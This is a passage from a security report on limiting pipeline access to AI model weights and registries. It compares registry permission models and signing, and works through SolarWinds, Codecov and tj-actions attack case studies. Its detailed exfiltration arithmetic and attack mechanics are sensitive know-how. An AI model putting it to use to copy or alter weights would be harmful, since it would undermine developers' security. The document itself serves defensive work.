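Those addresses matter because a registry often records only where the weights are, while the files sit in ordinary cloud storage. A job that also holds a key to the storage can fetch the files directly, regardless of the registry's permissions. Storage permissions can also be used to narrow access. With Amazon's SageMaker, the files are usually in the storage service S3, where an access policy can name a single file or folder, so an owner can permit a job to read exactly one checkpoint. The owner then has to change the policy for each new evaluation. A trusted service that starts the evaluations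 could automate this by giving each job a credential for its own checkpoint, as long as the job cannot choose which one.

Google's model registry is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists separate permissions to export, upload, update and delete models, and recommends custom roles because the predefined ones often include more permissions than a job needs. It lists a permission to set an access policy on an endpoint, where a deployed model handles requests, but none to set one on a model. This suggests that anyone whose role lets them export one model can export every model in the same project, so a sensitive model may need its own project.

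The mismatch is clearest at Weights & Biases. Its registry has a Viewer role that would seem ideal for evaluation, because it can download models but not change anything. But according to the company's *Configure registry access*, service accounts, the non-human accounts that pipelines use, cannot have that role. By default they get the Member role, which can also add models, delete whole collections and move most aliases.

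### Creating a version without promoting it

A conversion job needs permission to add a model version to the registry, and in some registries the same permission also allows it to put that version into service. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, which describes the permissions before version 3.17, lists "can update" as the permission required both to create a model version and to set an alias. An attacker who controlled the conversion job could therefore upload an altered model and, with one more request, give it the alias "@champion".

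Since MLflow 3.17, an administrator can give an account separate permissions to read a model and to edit versions. A job with both permissions could add a version without promoting it if the server treats moving an alias as a change to the model. MLflow does not specify which permission governs aliases, so a team should test this combination before relying on it. The permission to edit versions also applies to every model the account can read, which is all of them under the server's default settings.

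Unity Catalog, the registry of the data company Databricks, separates permissions more clearly. According to Microsoft's documentation, loading a model requires one privilege, adding a version requires another, and only the model's owner can set an alias. A conversion job with both privileges can do its work but cannot set an alias to promote the result. It can still read the model's other versions.

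On Hugging Face, publishing a model largely amounts to promoting it, because software that doesn't request a specific version gets the latest one on the main branch. A job that can write to that branch can therefore change what users of that software receive. Researchers have demonstrated a takeover of Hugging Face's own conversion service. To limit the damage from such a takeover, a project can send conversions to a separate repository and copy them over after a check. An organisation can also use the contributor role described in Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, which lets an account create repositories and modify only those it created. A conversion account with this role could not modify the originals, though it could overwrite its own earlier work. In 2026, Hugging Face introduced service accounts that can join resource groups and that use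 only fine-grained tokens.

Hugging Face's new trusted publishers require an exact match between the workflow's identity and the owner's conditions. Hugging Face recommends naming the branch and the workflow file in those conditions, as well as the GitHub repository. But its example workflow downloads an installation script and runs it in the job that obtains the publishing credential, so anyone who altered that script could publish a model. A cautious project would prepare the upload tool beforehand. Anyone with the Write role on a model's repository can add a trusted publisher, so an intruder who takes over such an account could authorise their own workflow and keep using it after the owner has recovered the account. The organisation's audit log would record the addition, but someone would have to check the log to notice it.

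Some registries barely separate permissions by task. According to Red Hat's *Managing model registry permissions*, anyone with access to a registry can store, version and deploy models. Red Hat's instructions for an earlier release also list deleting models, and explain how to give this access to every service account in a project at once. An owner who wants to separate evaluation access from release access would need separate registries.

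### Changing what users get

A release pipeline should be able to change one alias after somebody has approved the version. In Weights & Biases, a team can protect an alias so that only registry administrators can move it. This stops ordinary pipelines from moving the "production" alias, but a release pipeline would have to be an administrator, which would also let it add users and change their roles. In Unity Catalog, the release pipeline would have to own the model. If releases are infrequent, it is safer in both systems for a person to move the alias.

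Microsoft describes a procedure in which someone is notified when training finishes and approves the new version, after which the pipeline sets the "Champion" alias. (Databricks itself recommends automating deployment where possible.) But the pipeline can also set the alias without approval, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can skip the approval step. The approval protects against this attacker only if the registry, or another service that the pipeline cannot change, blocks unapproved changes to the alias.

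SageMaker can enforce such a rule. Its registry records a stage for each version, such as "Development" or "Production", and a status within that stage. The sample policies in AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* let a data scientist create a version with the status "Approved" in development. A quality specialist can propose a version for production by setting its status to "PendingApproval", and only the lead engineer can change that to "Approved". A pipeline given the quality specialist's role could not approve a version for production.

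These samples need changes before a team can use them, because they apply to every model in the account and the policy checks for a stage named "Staging" that the description calls "QA". SageMaker also has an older, separate approval status. Setting it to "Approved" can start a deployment, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. The `UpdateModelPackage` permission covers both the stage and the approval status, so a policy that restricts only the stage could leave a pipeline with a second way to release a model.

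A release job that can change only one alias can still point that alias to an older approved model, just as the holder of a stage-only npm token can move "latest" to an older package version. The older model may have weaker safeguards, but a registry that checks only for past approval will allow the change.

### Signing a model and checking it before use

The server that loads a model can itself check whether anyone has altered the files. In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a tool for this purpose. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, a configuration file and sometimes code. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signer can use a private key or a short-lived identity like those pipelines use for publishing.

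The server must check that the signature came from the signer it expects, because an attacker can validly sign an altered model with their own key. Then it must hash every file, compare the results with the manifest, and reject the model if a file is missing or has been added. At two gigabytes a second, this takes over eight minutes for a terabyte. The server must finish these checks before it opens the model, because some file formats can run code as soon as a program loads them. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes malicious models from 2023 and early 2024 whose hidden functions could send data out of the user's system.

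Signing alone doesn't stop someone from moving an alias back to an old version, because the old version's signature still verifies. To prevent this, the server needs a signed approval that names the manifest's hash and carries a date or sequence number, and the pipeline must not hold the key that signs approvals.

Converting a model changes the bytes in its weight files, so the original signature no longer matches them. If the conversion job signs its own output, an attacker who controls that job can get a valid signature on any model they produce. A second machine could repeat the conversion and compare the hashes before anything is signed, if the conversion produces the same bytes each time. Signing does not prevent an attacker from stealing the model.

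### How quickly a checkpoint can leave

Suppose an AI developer's registry holds 40 checkpoints of one terabyte each, and an evaluation job has a credential that can read all of them for an hour. An attacker takes over the job and copies files to an outside server at 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second. Each checkpoint takes 800 seconds to copy, or a little over 13 minutes, so in an hour the attacker can copy four whole checkpoints and half of a fifth.

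If the connection carries *r* bytes a second, the credential lasts *t* seconds, and the credential can read *N* checkpoints of *s* bytes each, the attacker gets at most min(*N*, ⌊*rt*/*s*⌋) whole checkpoints. The limit is four if the credential can read all 40 checkpoints, and one if it can read only the checkpoint that the job evaluates.

Shortening the credential's life protects weights poorly on its own. If the company cut it to ten minutes, the attacker would run out of time three quarters of the way through the first checkpoint. But the evaluation job also has to load the checkpoint. Over an equally fast connection, this takes the same 800 seconds, so the credential would expire before the job finished loading. The attacker could also request a fresh credential from inside the job, which long jobs have to do anyway.

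A limit on the rate of outbound traffic slows a thief who is trying to copy a checkpoint out of the company's network. The runner can still load the checkpoint from the registry at full speed, as its job requires.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte out | Data lost in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 4.5 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 450 gigabytes |
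| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 45 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.5 gigabytes |

At the lowest rate, an attacker who controlled the job for an hour would get less than half a percent of one checkpoint. Copying the whole checkpoint would take days, giving the company time to notice.

The limit on outbound traffic has to cover the whole network. If each runner may send 10 megabits a second, an attacker who controls a hundred of them can copy out the terabyte of weights in 2.2 hours. The registry must also refuse downloads from outside the network. Otherwise the attacker can send out the credential, which is only a few hundred bytes, and use it to download the weights from another computer. For this reason, a company that keeps its weights on a public hosting service cannot rely on limiting its own runners.

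Attackers can also shrink the files. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the transfer time from nine days to a little over two. A model with seven billion weights is only 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and could be copied out in about three hours even at the lowest rate. The limit has no effect on tampering, because a request to move an alias is tiny.

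### What RAND and AI developers advise

Most published advice on protecting model weights is about people and the machines that store the files, and it covers pipelines mainly by implication. RAND's 2024 report identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. RAND concentrates on the weights because an attacker who obtained them could abuse the model almost without restraint. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

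RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends restricting weights by role and privilege, monitoring their versions, encrypting them, and limiting access to "authorized personnel only". An organization could follow this advice and still overlook its pipelines, because they are not personnel. If ten vetted employees can read the weights, but so can a pipeline whose workflow two hundred developers can edit, then in practice two hundred and ten people may have access. Encryption does not help much here, because a job that is allowed to load the model can also decrypt it.

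Narrowing access to the registry also does not protect a developer's research methods. RAND notes in a later report that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, but that algorithmic insights are scattered through code, documents and conversations. A build pipeline has to read the code, so an attacker who controls it may learn how the developer trains its models even if the pipeline cannot read the weights.

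In October 2023, OpenAI said only that it was investing in safeguards against insider threats and that it did not distribute unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Its June 2024 post on securing research infrastructure addressed pipelines directly. OpenAI restricted who could create, access and trigger its infrastructure pipelines to protect the secrets available to them, and required several people to approve code before it reached a deployment branch. It also required more than one person to approve access to stored research weights, and allowed the research network to connect only to listed internet addresses.

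Such a list stops an attacker from sending weights to an arbitrary server. It is less effective if it includes a service where anyone can open an account, such as a code-hosting site, because the attacker can upload the files there. A limit on the volume of outgoing data covers that case. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said it was restricting the rate at which data could leave the systems that held the weights, a measure that takes advantage of the weights' size. It also described requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. The announcement was not specifically about pipelines, but a compromised job inside those systems would face the same limit.

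### Stolen and altered weights in public cases

No well-known public case shows an attacker stealing or altering a model's weights through a compromised build pipeline. Two of the best-known leaks came from people who had received copies legitimately, so narrower pipeline permissions would not have prevented them. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

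The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such theft of weights has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may notice only if it logs downloads and someone checks the logs. A developer that does notice may tell only a regulator, or nobody, since customers have lost nothing of their own. If five such thefts had happened and each independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

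How much a lack of reported tampering tells us depends on the model. Thousands of people may hold earlier copies of a popular open model, and any of them could find that a file with the same version number now has a different hash. Years without such a discovery are therefore some evidence that the file hasn't been altered. This comparison isn't possible for a private model, which has no outside copies, and it can't reveal changes an attacker made to an open model before its first release, because every outside copy would include them.

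## SolarWinds: a build server that altered its own product

In 2020, intruders tampered with Orion, a suite of network-monitoring programs from the American company SolarWinds. A program they had planted on a build server altered the code while the server was compiling it, leaving the stored source code unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update. Every copy of the update included the change, so customers had no clean version to compare it with.

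### From first access to discovery

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity that investigators had found to September 2019. About four months later, the company moved the start back, reporting that the intruders had been inside its systems for at least nine months before they first tested their method in October 2019.

| Date | Event |
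|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders gain access to SolarWinds' systems |
| September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity in the company's first timeline |
| October 2019 | An Orion release includes the intruders' test changes |
| 20 February 2020 | The planted program begins inserting the backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases backdoored versions of Orion |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from the build environment |
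| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

In the October test, the intruders added empty classes, pieces of code that do nothing, to see whether developers would notice. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this and other steps from published reports on the attack. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor more than a year after the test. By then, two customers had reported problems to SolarWinds that the company later thought might be related. SolarWinds had investigated one of these problems with the customer and two outside security firms, but none of them had found the backdoor.

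The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021.

### How the planted program worked

Investigators named the planted program SUNSPOT and the backdoor it inserted SUNBURST. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms SolarWinds hired, explains how the program worked. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether the server was running the tool that compiles software. If the tool was compiling Orion, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file and replaced the file with a version containing SUNBURST before the compiler read it. SUNSPOT restored the original when the build ended, so a developer who inspected the folder afterwards would have found the correct file.

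The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if it matched the version the attackers expected, and the inserted code suppressed compiler warnings about itself. The attackers also seem to have built in a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting a replacement.

SUNBURST was also hard to find by testing the finished product. *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021) describes about 4,000 lines of code that did nothing for at least twelve days. The backdoor also stayed inactive on any network whose name contained "test" or "SolarWinds", and shut down if it found common malware analysis tools. If SolarWinds had run each new version on its own network for a month before release, testers would probably have seen nothing unusual.

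### How many customers the attackers reached

SolarWinds said that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and estimated that the attackers then hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact its operators. The company found signs of contact with the attackers' servers in only a very small proportion of the rest.

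The lower figure is SolarWinds' own estimate, based on a sample of internet address lookups, and the company had an interest in a low number. SolarWinds said the figure was consistent with US government estimates. It also fits the backdoor's purpose. SUNBURST could do little except survey a system and install further malware, which let the attackers choose whom to pursue. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that investigators had found one of those later programs on networks at the departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury.

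### What the attackers could do on the build server

Investigators found that SUNSPOT ran on a build server, restarted whenever the server did, and could read other programs' memory and overwrite Orion's source files there. SolarWinds found that the intruders had compromised credentials and had lasting access to its development environment and email. The company believes they copied source code, but it could not recover the contents of the files they moved.

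SUNSPOT probably ran with at least administrator rights. It switched on a Windows privilege that lets one program inspect another. A program can switch on this privilege only if the account running it already holds the privilege, and by default only administrators and the system's own accounts do.

The public record doesn't show whose rights those were. They could have belonged to the account that ran the builds, an engineer who maintained the server, or someone with control over the whole company network. The record also doesn't show how the attackers put SUNSPOT on the server, which Hamer and colleagues still listed as unknown in 2025. SolarWinds has not published what the build account could do in the artifact store, or whether the build server held the signing key or sent files elsewhere for signing.

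Even how the attackers first got into the company is uncertain. In 2021, SolarWinds thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or deceiving an employee. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued the company in 2023, said, as quoted by TechTarget, that the earliest confirmed access was through a weakness in the VPN, the system employees use to connect from outside. The two accounts may be compatible if the weakness was in how SolarWinds had set up the VPN.

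The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds had only two of 43 recommended access controls in place, and that executives had heard repeatedly that the company did not limit employees to the access they needed, according to NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls*. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without a trial. The allegations make it more likely that somebody had excess access to the build server, but they concern the company in general and don't identify an account that the attackers used.

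### Verdict on the artifact store: not affected

Narrower rights to the artifact store would not have stopped SUNSPOT or reduced the harm. Orion's build had to produce a new version of Orion and submit it for release, and SUNSPOT altered that version. Even if SolarWinds had limited the build's credential to one product, allowed it only to create new versions, and made it expire within minutes, the poisoned release would still have gone out. SolarWinds found no SUNBURST in its more than 70 other products, so any right the Orion build had to publish those products did not contribute to the known harm.

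A separate publishing job or a human approver wouldn't have helped either, since each would have received the altered file as an expected release.

It is less certain whether narrower permissions on the build server itself would have helped, because that depends on whose rights SUNSPOT used. Compiling a program doesn't normally require administrator rights. If SUNSPOT ran under a build account that had them, they were excess access, and removing them would have prevented the attack as the attackers carried it out. If the attackers used the account of an engineer who needed those rights to maintain the server, limiting the account to what the task required would have changed nothing. The public evidence doesn't establish which happened.

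### A valid signature on a poisoned file

SolarWinds' signature on the backdoored file was genuine. It showed that the file came from SolarWinds and had not changed since the company signed it. Customers who checked the signature probably also assumed that the file contained only what SolarWinds' developers had written.

A provenance attestation would have had the same problem. It would have correctly named the commit the server fetched, but a customer could have read every line of that commit without finding SUNBURST, because the attackers never put it there. Malicious packages in the later attack on TanStack also carried valid attestations.

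More detailed records would have helped only if they captured the source files as the compiler read them. Hashes of every source file taken before and after compiling would both have matched the repository, because SUNSPOT made its change after the build began and undid it at the end. A hash of what the compiler read would have exposed the replacement, but an attacker with administrator rights on the same machine might have been able to falsify that record.

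### Controlling what runs on the build server

SolarWinds could have allowed the build server to run only a fixed list of programs. The list would have had to identify each program by its hash or its maker's signature, because SUNSPOT's filename resembled that of a Windows component. SolarWinds would also have had to prevent the server's own administrators from changing the rules, or an attacker with their rights could have added SUNSPOT to the list.

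Hamer and colleagues offer some broader support for controls of this kind. They studied 106 reports on three attacks, including SolarWinds, and matched the attackers' techniques to defences from ten security frameworks. They scored each defence by multiplying the number of attacks it addressed by the number of techniques it countered. Role-based access control scored highest, at 90, followed by system monitoring at 87 and control of network boundaries at 75.

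These scores don't measure whether access control would have kept SUNSPOT off the server. The attackers used many of the SolarWinds attack's 94 techniques later, inside customers' networks, and a defence gets as much credit for countering one of those as for countering the insertion itself. The researchers also found that SLSA, the provenance framework, includes only 8% of the defences relevant to SolarWinds, but SLSA is mainly about builds and was never meant to protect a customer's email.

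Temporary build machines would have made the attack harder to sustain. SUNSPOT stayed on a long-lived server and restarted with it, so one installation could affect every Orion build for months. If SolarWinds had created a clean machine for each build and destroyed it afterwards, the attackers would have had to infect each new machine in time or alter the template used to create the machines. An altered template would have put SUNSPOT on every new machine, so the company would have needed to guard the template at least as carefully as it had guarded the old server.

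### Comparing independent builds

A company can also build the same source code on two machines that different people control and compare the results. If SUNSPOT is on only one machine, only that machine's output will contain SUNBURST. The hashes will differ, and the company can stop the release without knowing anything about the malware.

Comparing builds works only if two untampered builds produce identical files, and often they don't. A compiler may insert the time or a random identifier, or process files in a different order. Engineers have to remove these differences, which is called making the build deterministic or reproducible. Otherwise, comparisons fail even without tampering, and people learn to ignore the alarm.

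Comparing the builds also narrows access, because an account that controls only one build cannot change the product unnoticed. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of taking over each build environment in a given year. If the two are independent, the chance that they take over both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If there is also a 3% chance that they steal an administrator's account with access to both, the total rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%. About three quarters of that risk comes from the shared account.

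Two builds will also match if their shared source is already malicious. In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent over two years gaining the trust of a small open-source project, became a maintainer and then published a release with a backdoor hidden partly in its test files. Building that release on two clean machines would have put the same backdoor in both builds.

*Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach, which tries to make a single build trustworthy by running it inside a trusted execution environment. This is a part of the processor that protects a program from the rest of the machine and can certify what is running inside it. A program like SUNSPOT elsewhere on the server should then be unable to reach the source files during the build. Users would not need a second build for comparison, but they would have to trust the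 processor's maker and the software inside the protected environment.

### Would SolarWinds' new build process have caught the change?

After the attack, SolarWinds redesigned its build process to compare separate builds of the same product. It now creates a new build environment for each run and destroys it afterwards. *Secure by Design*, SolarWinds' 2023 guide for US government customers, describes a standard environment that builds the product and then passes the job to a validation environment, which repeats the build without an internet connection. Each step signs its output, and the next step verifies the signature. SolarWinds says that building in parallel gives it a basis for detecting unexpected modifications.

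That claim is convincing for the attack as it happened. In the standard environment, SUNSPOT would have changed one of Orion's compiled files, while the validation environment would have produced the same file without the 4,000 extra lines. Comparing the two files would probably have caught even the harmless test of October 2019, four months before the backdoor. The signed steps alone would not have revealed the tampering, because SUNSPOT acted during a step, and that step would have signed the altered output.

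Comparing the builds and blocking any release that didn't match would have prevented the attack if the attackers controlled only one environment. But these attackers had months to study the company and would have had reason to look for a way into the second. SolarWinds wrote in 2021 that its environments would have no overlapping privileges. The 2023 guide has a weaker rule, that no single person can access all three. SolarWinds' *Setting the new standard in secure software development* describes the third environment as one that scans the product, so the comparison seems to depend on just two builds. Under the guide's rule, one person could still have access to both and alter them.

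The validation environment cannot download anything from the internet, and it receives its jobs from the standard environment. If the source code also arrives that way, an attacker in the standard environment could alter it before passing it on, and the two builds would still match. SUNSPOT made its change later, during compilation, but the attackers could have adapted it. To detect this, the validation environment would need to check the source against a hash that the standard environment cannot change.

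SolarWinds also acknowledges that it cannot build its Windows installers deterministically. It therefore records a hash of each installer and compares the reproducible components inside it. SUNBURST was in one of those components, so this comparison should have been enough to detect it in 2020. An attacker might instead change the installer's own instructions, and the guide doesn't explain whether the comparison covers them.

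Nearly all the evidence for the new process comes from SolarWinds, which sells the software. Its guide mentions tests by internal and external teams of hired attackers but gives no results. SolarWinds was more candid in an earlier post about measuring itself against SLSA, where it wrote that its build processes varied in maturity from product to product and that some gaps remained.

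## Codecov and tj-actions: shared build tools that exposed their users' secrets

SolarWinds' intruders altered a product that customers installed, whereas attackers in 2021 and 2025 altered small tools that thousands of organisations ran inside their own build pipelines. Codecov's tool, altered in 2021, uploaded reports on how much of a program's code its tests had covered. The 2025 target, tj-actions/changed-files, listed the files that a proposed change would touch. Neither tool needed a signing key or a cloud password, but many pipelines ran them in jobs that held such secrets, which the altered versions exposed.

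### How Codecov's script collected secrets

Codecov's customers uploaded their reports with the Bash Uploader, a script that many pipelines downloaded from Codecov's website on each run. Anyone who could change that file could run code in all of those pipelines.

Codecov kept the file in Google's cloud storage. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker found a key to that storage in an intermediate layer of a container image that the company had published for customers who run the service on their own machines. Each layer of an image records the file changes from one build step. If one step adds a key and a later step deletes it, the finished system no longer contains the key, but anyone with the image can still extract it from the earlier layer.

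On 31 January 2021, the attacker used the key to replace the script with a version containing one extra line, which sent the address of the customer's repository and all of the script's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are named values that a program inherits when it starts, and pipelines commonly use them to pass secrets to the tools in a job. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the altered script was online during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April, so a customer whose pipeline ran only outside those periods got the clean version. Codecov's ready-made components for the pipeline services GitHub Actions, CircleCI and Bitrise used the same script, so they exposed their users too.

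A customer discovered the change on 1 April, when the downloaded script didn't match the hash Codecov published on GitHub. The stolen storage key didn't give access to GitHub, so it couldn't be used to change the hash there. More than 29,000 organisations used Codecov's tools, according to *Codecov bash uploader security issue*, a post by CloudSkiff, which was one of them. Any of them could have made the same comparison during the previous two months, but Codecov admitted that it hadn't properly documented how.

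### HashiCorp's signing key

HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform, ran the affected script in a small number of its pipelines. According to its security bulletin *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), the environment variables in those pipelines included the private key HashiCorp used to sign the hashes of its releases.

An attacker with that key could have signed the hash of a malicious file, and a customer's software would have accepted the signature as HashiCorp's. Terraform was especially exposed because it automatically downloads add-ons and verifies their signatures. The attacker would still have needed a way to deliver the file, because the key did not allow uploads to HashiCorp's download site.

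HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had misused the key or altered its software, but it still had to revoke the key, re-sign most of its existing releases and publish new versions of Terraform that trusted the replacement key. It announced the change on 22 April, 81 days after the attacker first altered the script. It did not have to replace the separate signing arrangements for its Mac and Windows programs and its Linux packages.

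### Verdict on Codecov: prevented at Codecov, limited for its customers

Codecov would have prevented the attack by keeping the power to overwrite the live script out of the image build, since building an image for customers to install does not require it. Codecov has not said what the key was for. If the build only needed to fetch a file from storage, a read-only key would have been enough, and an attacker who extracted it could have downloaded the script but not replaced it. If the key was for releasing new versions of the script, it had to allow overwriting the file, but the image build did not need that key.

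Excess access of this kind is hard to notice afterwards. Codecov wrote that companies still struggle to answer basic questions about a key, such as when it was created, where it is used and how to revoke it. It built a tool to track its keys and set up an alert for any change to the script. Such an alert could have cut the attack from two months to perhaps a few hours.

Customers could not stop anyone from changing Codecov's script, but they decided which secrets it could read. A coverage job needs the code, the test results and a way to send a report to Codecov. If customers had given it nothing else, the attacker would have obtained only the repository's address and perhaps a credential for uploading coverage reports. HashiCorp could have prevented the exposure of its signing key by keeping it out of the coverage job.

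### A company that kept its secrets in another job

CloudSkiff made driftctl, an open-source program that detects when a company's cloud systems no longer match their written configuration. Like HashiCorp, CloudSkiff ran Codecov's script in its pipeline, but it reported that the attacker could not have obtained its sensitive variables. CircleCI, its pipeline service, lets a customer put secrets in a named group called a context and attach the group to particular jobs. CloudSkiff attached its secrets only to the job that deployed the software, so the Codecov script, which ran in the test job, had no access to them.

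HashiCorp and CloudSkiff are a natural comparison because they used the same tool and differed mainly in where they kept their secrets. The evidence for CloudSkiff's good outcome is its own blog post, which includes no logs or outside investigation, and a company has reason to publicise a precaution that worked. Its explanation is still plausible, because a script can't send out a variable that its job never received.

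Dividing secrets between jobs doesn't protect them from a breach of the pipeline service, which stores them all. In January 2023, CircleCI disclosed a security incident to its customers. In *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023), HashiCorp describes how it then replaced every secret it had stored in CircleCI or connected to it. These included the signing key for its Linux packages, which the Codecov incident had not exposed. A project that uses short-lived identities can avoid storing upload credentials with the pipeline service, but a long-lived signing key stored there would still be at risk.

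### From SpotBugs to tj-actions

The attack on tj-actions/changed-files came to light on 14 March 2025, but it had begun months earlier in an unrelated project. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, written by Gil, Hahami and colleagues for the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces how the attackers moved through three groups of open-source projects, using a personal access token stolen from each to get into the next.

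They started with SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs. On 28 November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer who was having technical trouble with a pipeline in a side repository, sonar-findbugs, changed one of its workflows to use the maintainer's own token. The workflow ran on the risky pull_request_target trigger. Eight days later, an attacker obtained the token by opening a pull request that altered a file the workflow would execute.

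Nothing more seems to have happened for three months. On the morning of 11 March 2025, the attackers used the token to make a throwaway account a member of SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, the account uploaded a workflow on a new branch, which it deleted within a second. The workflow collected all of the repository's secrets, including the token of another maintainer, who worked on both SpotBugs and reviewdog, a family of code-review tools.

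At 18:42 UTC the same evening, the attackers used this second token to move the "v1" tag of the action reviewdog/action-setup to malicious code. They moved it back at 20:31. In between, tj-actions ran a pipeline that checked the code of changed-files for errors. The pipeline used the action eslint-changed-files, which in turn loaded action-setup through the "v1" tag. The malicious code took a tj-actions bot token that could write to changed-files.

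### Evidence that Coinbase was the first target

On 14 March at 15:10 UTC, a pipeline at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ran a malicious version of changed-files. The pipeline belonged to agentkit, an open-source project that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. The wider attack began less than two hours later.

Gil and colleagues found the run in agentkit's logs, and also found that throwaway accounts linked to the attack had copied three Coinbase repositories on 12 and 13 March and experimented with agentkit's workflow. Gil told The Hacker News (2025) that the attackers had written this version of the code to run only in Coinbase's repositories. Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers at the security company Wiz also concluded that Coinbase was the original target. These findings are strong evidence that the attackers went after Coinbase first, although Gil and colleagues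 could not rule out similar attacks on other organisations.

The attackers are less likely to have had Coinbase in mind from the beginning. Coinbase added changed-files to the agentkit workflow only on 7 March 2025, three months after they stole the first token. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attackers might have been watching which projects used changed-files and waiting for a valuable one. The dates fit, since the attackers returned to SpotBugs four days after Coinbase added the action.

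The Coinbase run gave the attackers a temporary repository token with write access to agentkit. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, which removed the workflow at 16:37 and later said the attack had done no damage. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attackers released malicious code to every user of changed-files. Gil guesses that they expected to lose their access soon and decided to use it while they could.

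### How moving the tags exposed secrets in build logs

At 16:57 UTC, the attackers pointed all 361 version tags of changed-files at a single malicious commit (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). Workflows that referred to the action by tag received the malicious code on their next run, as happened to trivy-action's users a year later. Specifying an exact version such as "v44.5.1" gave no protection, because that is also a tag.

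The change was hard for outsiders to see. The attackers had put Renovate's name on the malicious commit, and Renovate is a bot that routinely updates dependencies. Gil and colleagues also note that GitHub does not record tag changes in the audit logs of organisations on its free plan.

The malicious code searched the memory of the program that controls the runner's job for secrets. It printed what it found to the build log, the record of a job's output. GitHub blanks out secrets it recognises in a log, but the code had encoded them first. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so anyone could decode the secrets printed there. Wiz saw no sign that the code had also sent secrets to a server controlled by the attackers.

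Codecov's altered script collected only the environment variables passed to it, so a customer could have protected a secret by giving it only to a different step in the same job. The malicious version of changed-files read memory that also held the secrets for the job's other steps, so a user would have had to move the secret to another job, as CloudSkiff had done.

The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring software flagged an unexpected network connection from a runner. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that GitHub took the action offline at 14:00 UTC on 15 March, about 21 hours after the attackers moved the tags. GitHub restored a clean version that evening.

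### From 23,000 repositories to 218

Sharma reported that more than 23,000 repositories used changed-files. Some news outlets, including SC Media in a brief, wrongly reported that secrets had leaked from 23,000 repositories. The security company Endor Labs searched for leaked secrets and found them in 218 repositories, just under 1% of the 23,000.

Endor Labs used GitHub's API to find repositories that used the action, then checked which had run it and whether any secrets had leaked. Its technology chief, Dimitri Stiliadis, described the method in an interview with Open Source Security (2025). The analysis covered the 22 hours from 16:00 UTC on 14 March to 14:00 the next day. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives the intermediate figures.

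| Repositories | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Used changed-files, by the widely quoted count | Over 23,000 | |
| Referred to it, in Endor Labs' search | 5,416 | 24% |
| Ran it during the 22 hours | 614 | 11% |
| Printed secrets in their logs | 218 | 36% |

The drop from the first row to the second may be due more to how people counted than to the attack. OX Security's own search of public repositories found about 11,100 that referred to the action by a version tag. Gil and colleagues followed the chain of actions that depend on reviewdog/action-setup and counted nearly 160,000 dependents at the third level. That is an estimate of how far an attack could have spread. To get that far, the attackers would often have needed to steal another token at each level, as they did at tj-actions.

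The drop from 5,416 to 614 was mostly luck, because most projects didn't run the workflow while the malicious tags were in place, from Friday afternoon UTC until Saturday. If the attack had started on a Monday and gone unnoticed for a few days, the total would probably have been much higher. More than a third of the repositories that did run the action leaked secrets. Endor Labs said some of the others had referred to the action by commit hash, and some had run it in the hour before the attackers moved the tags.

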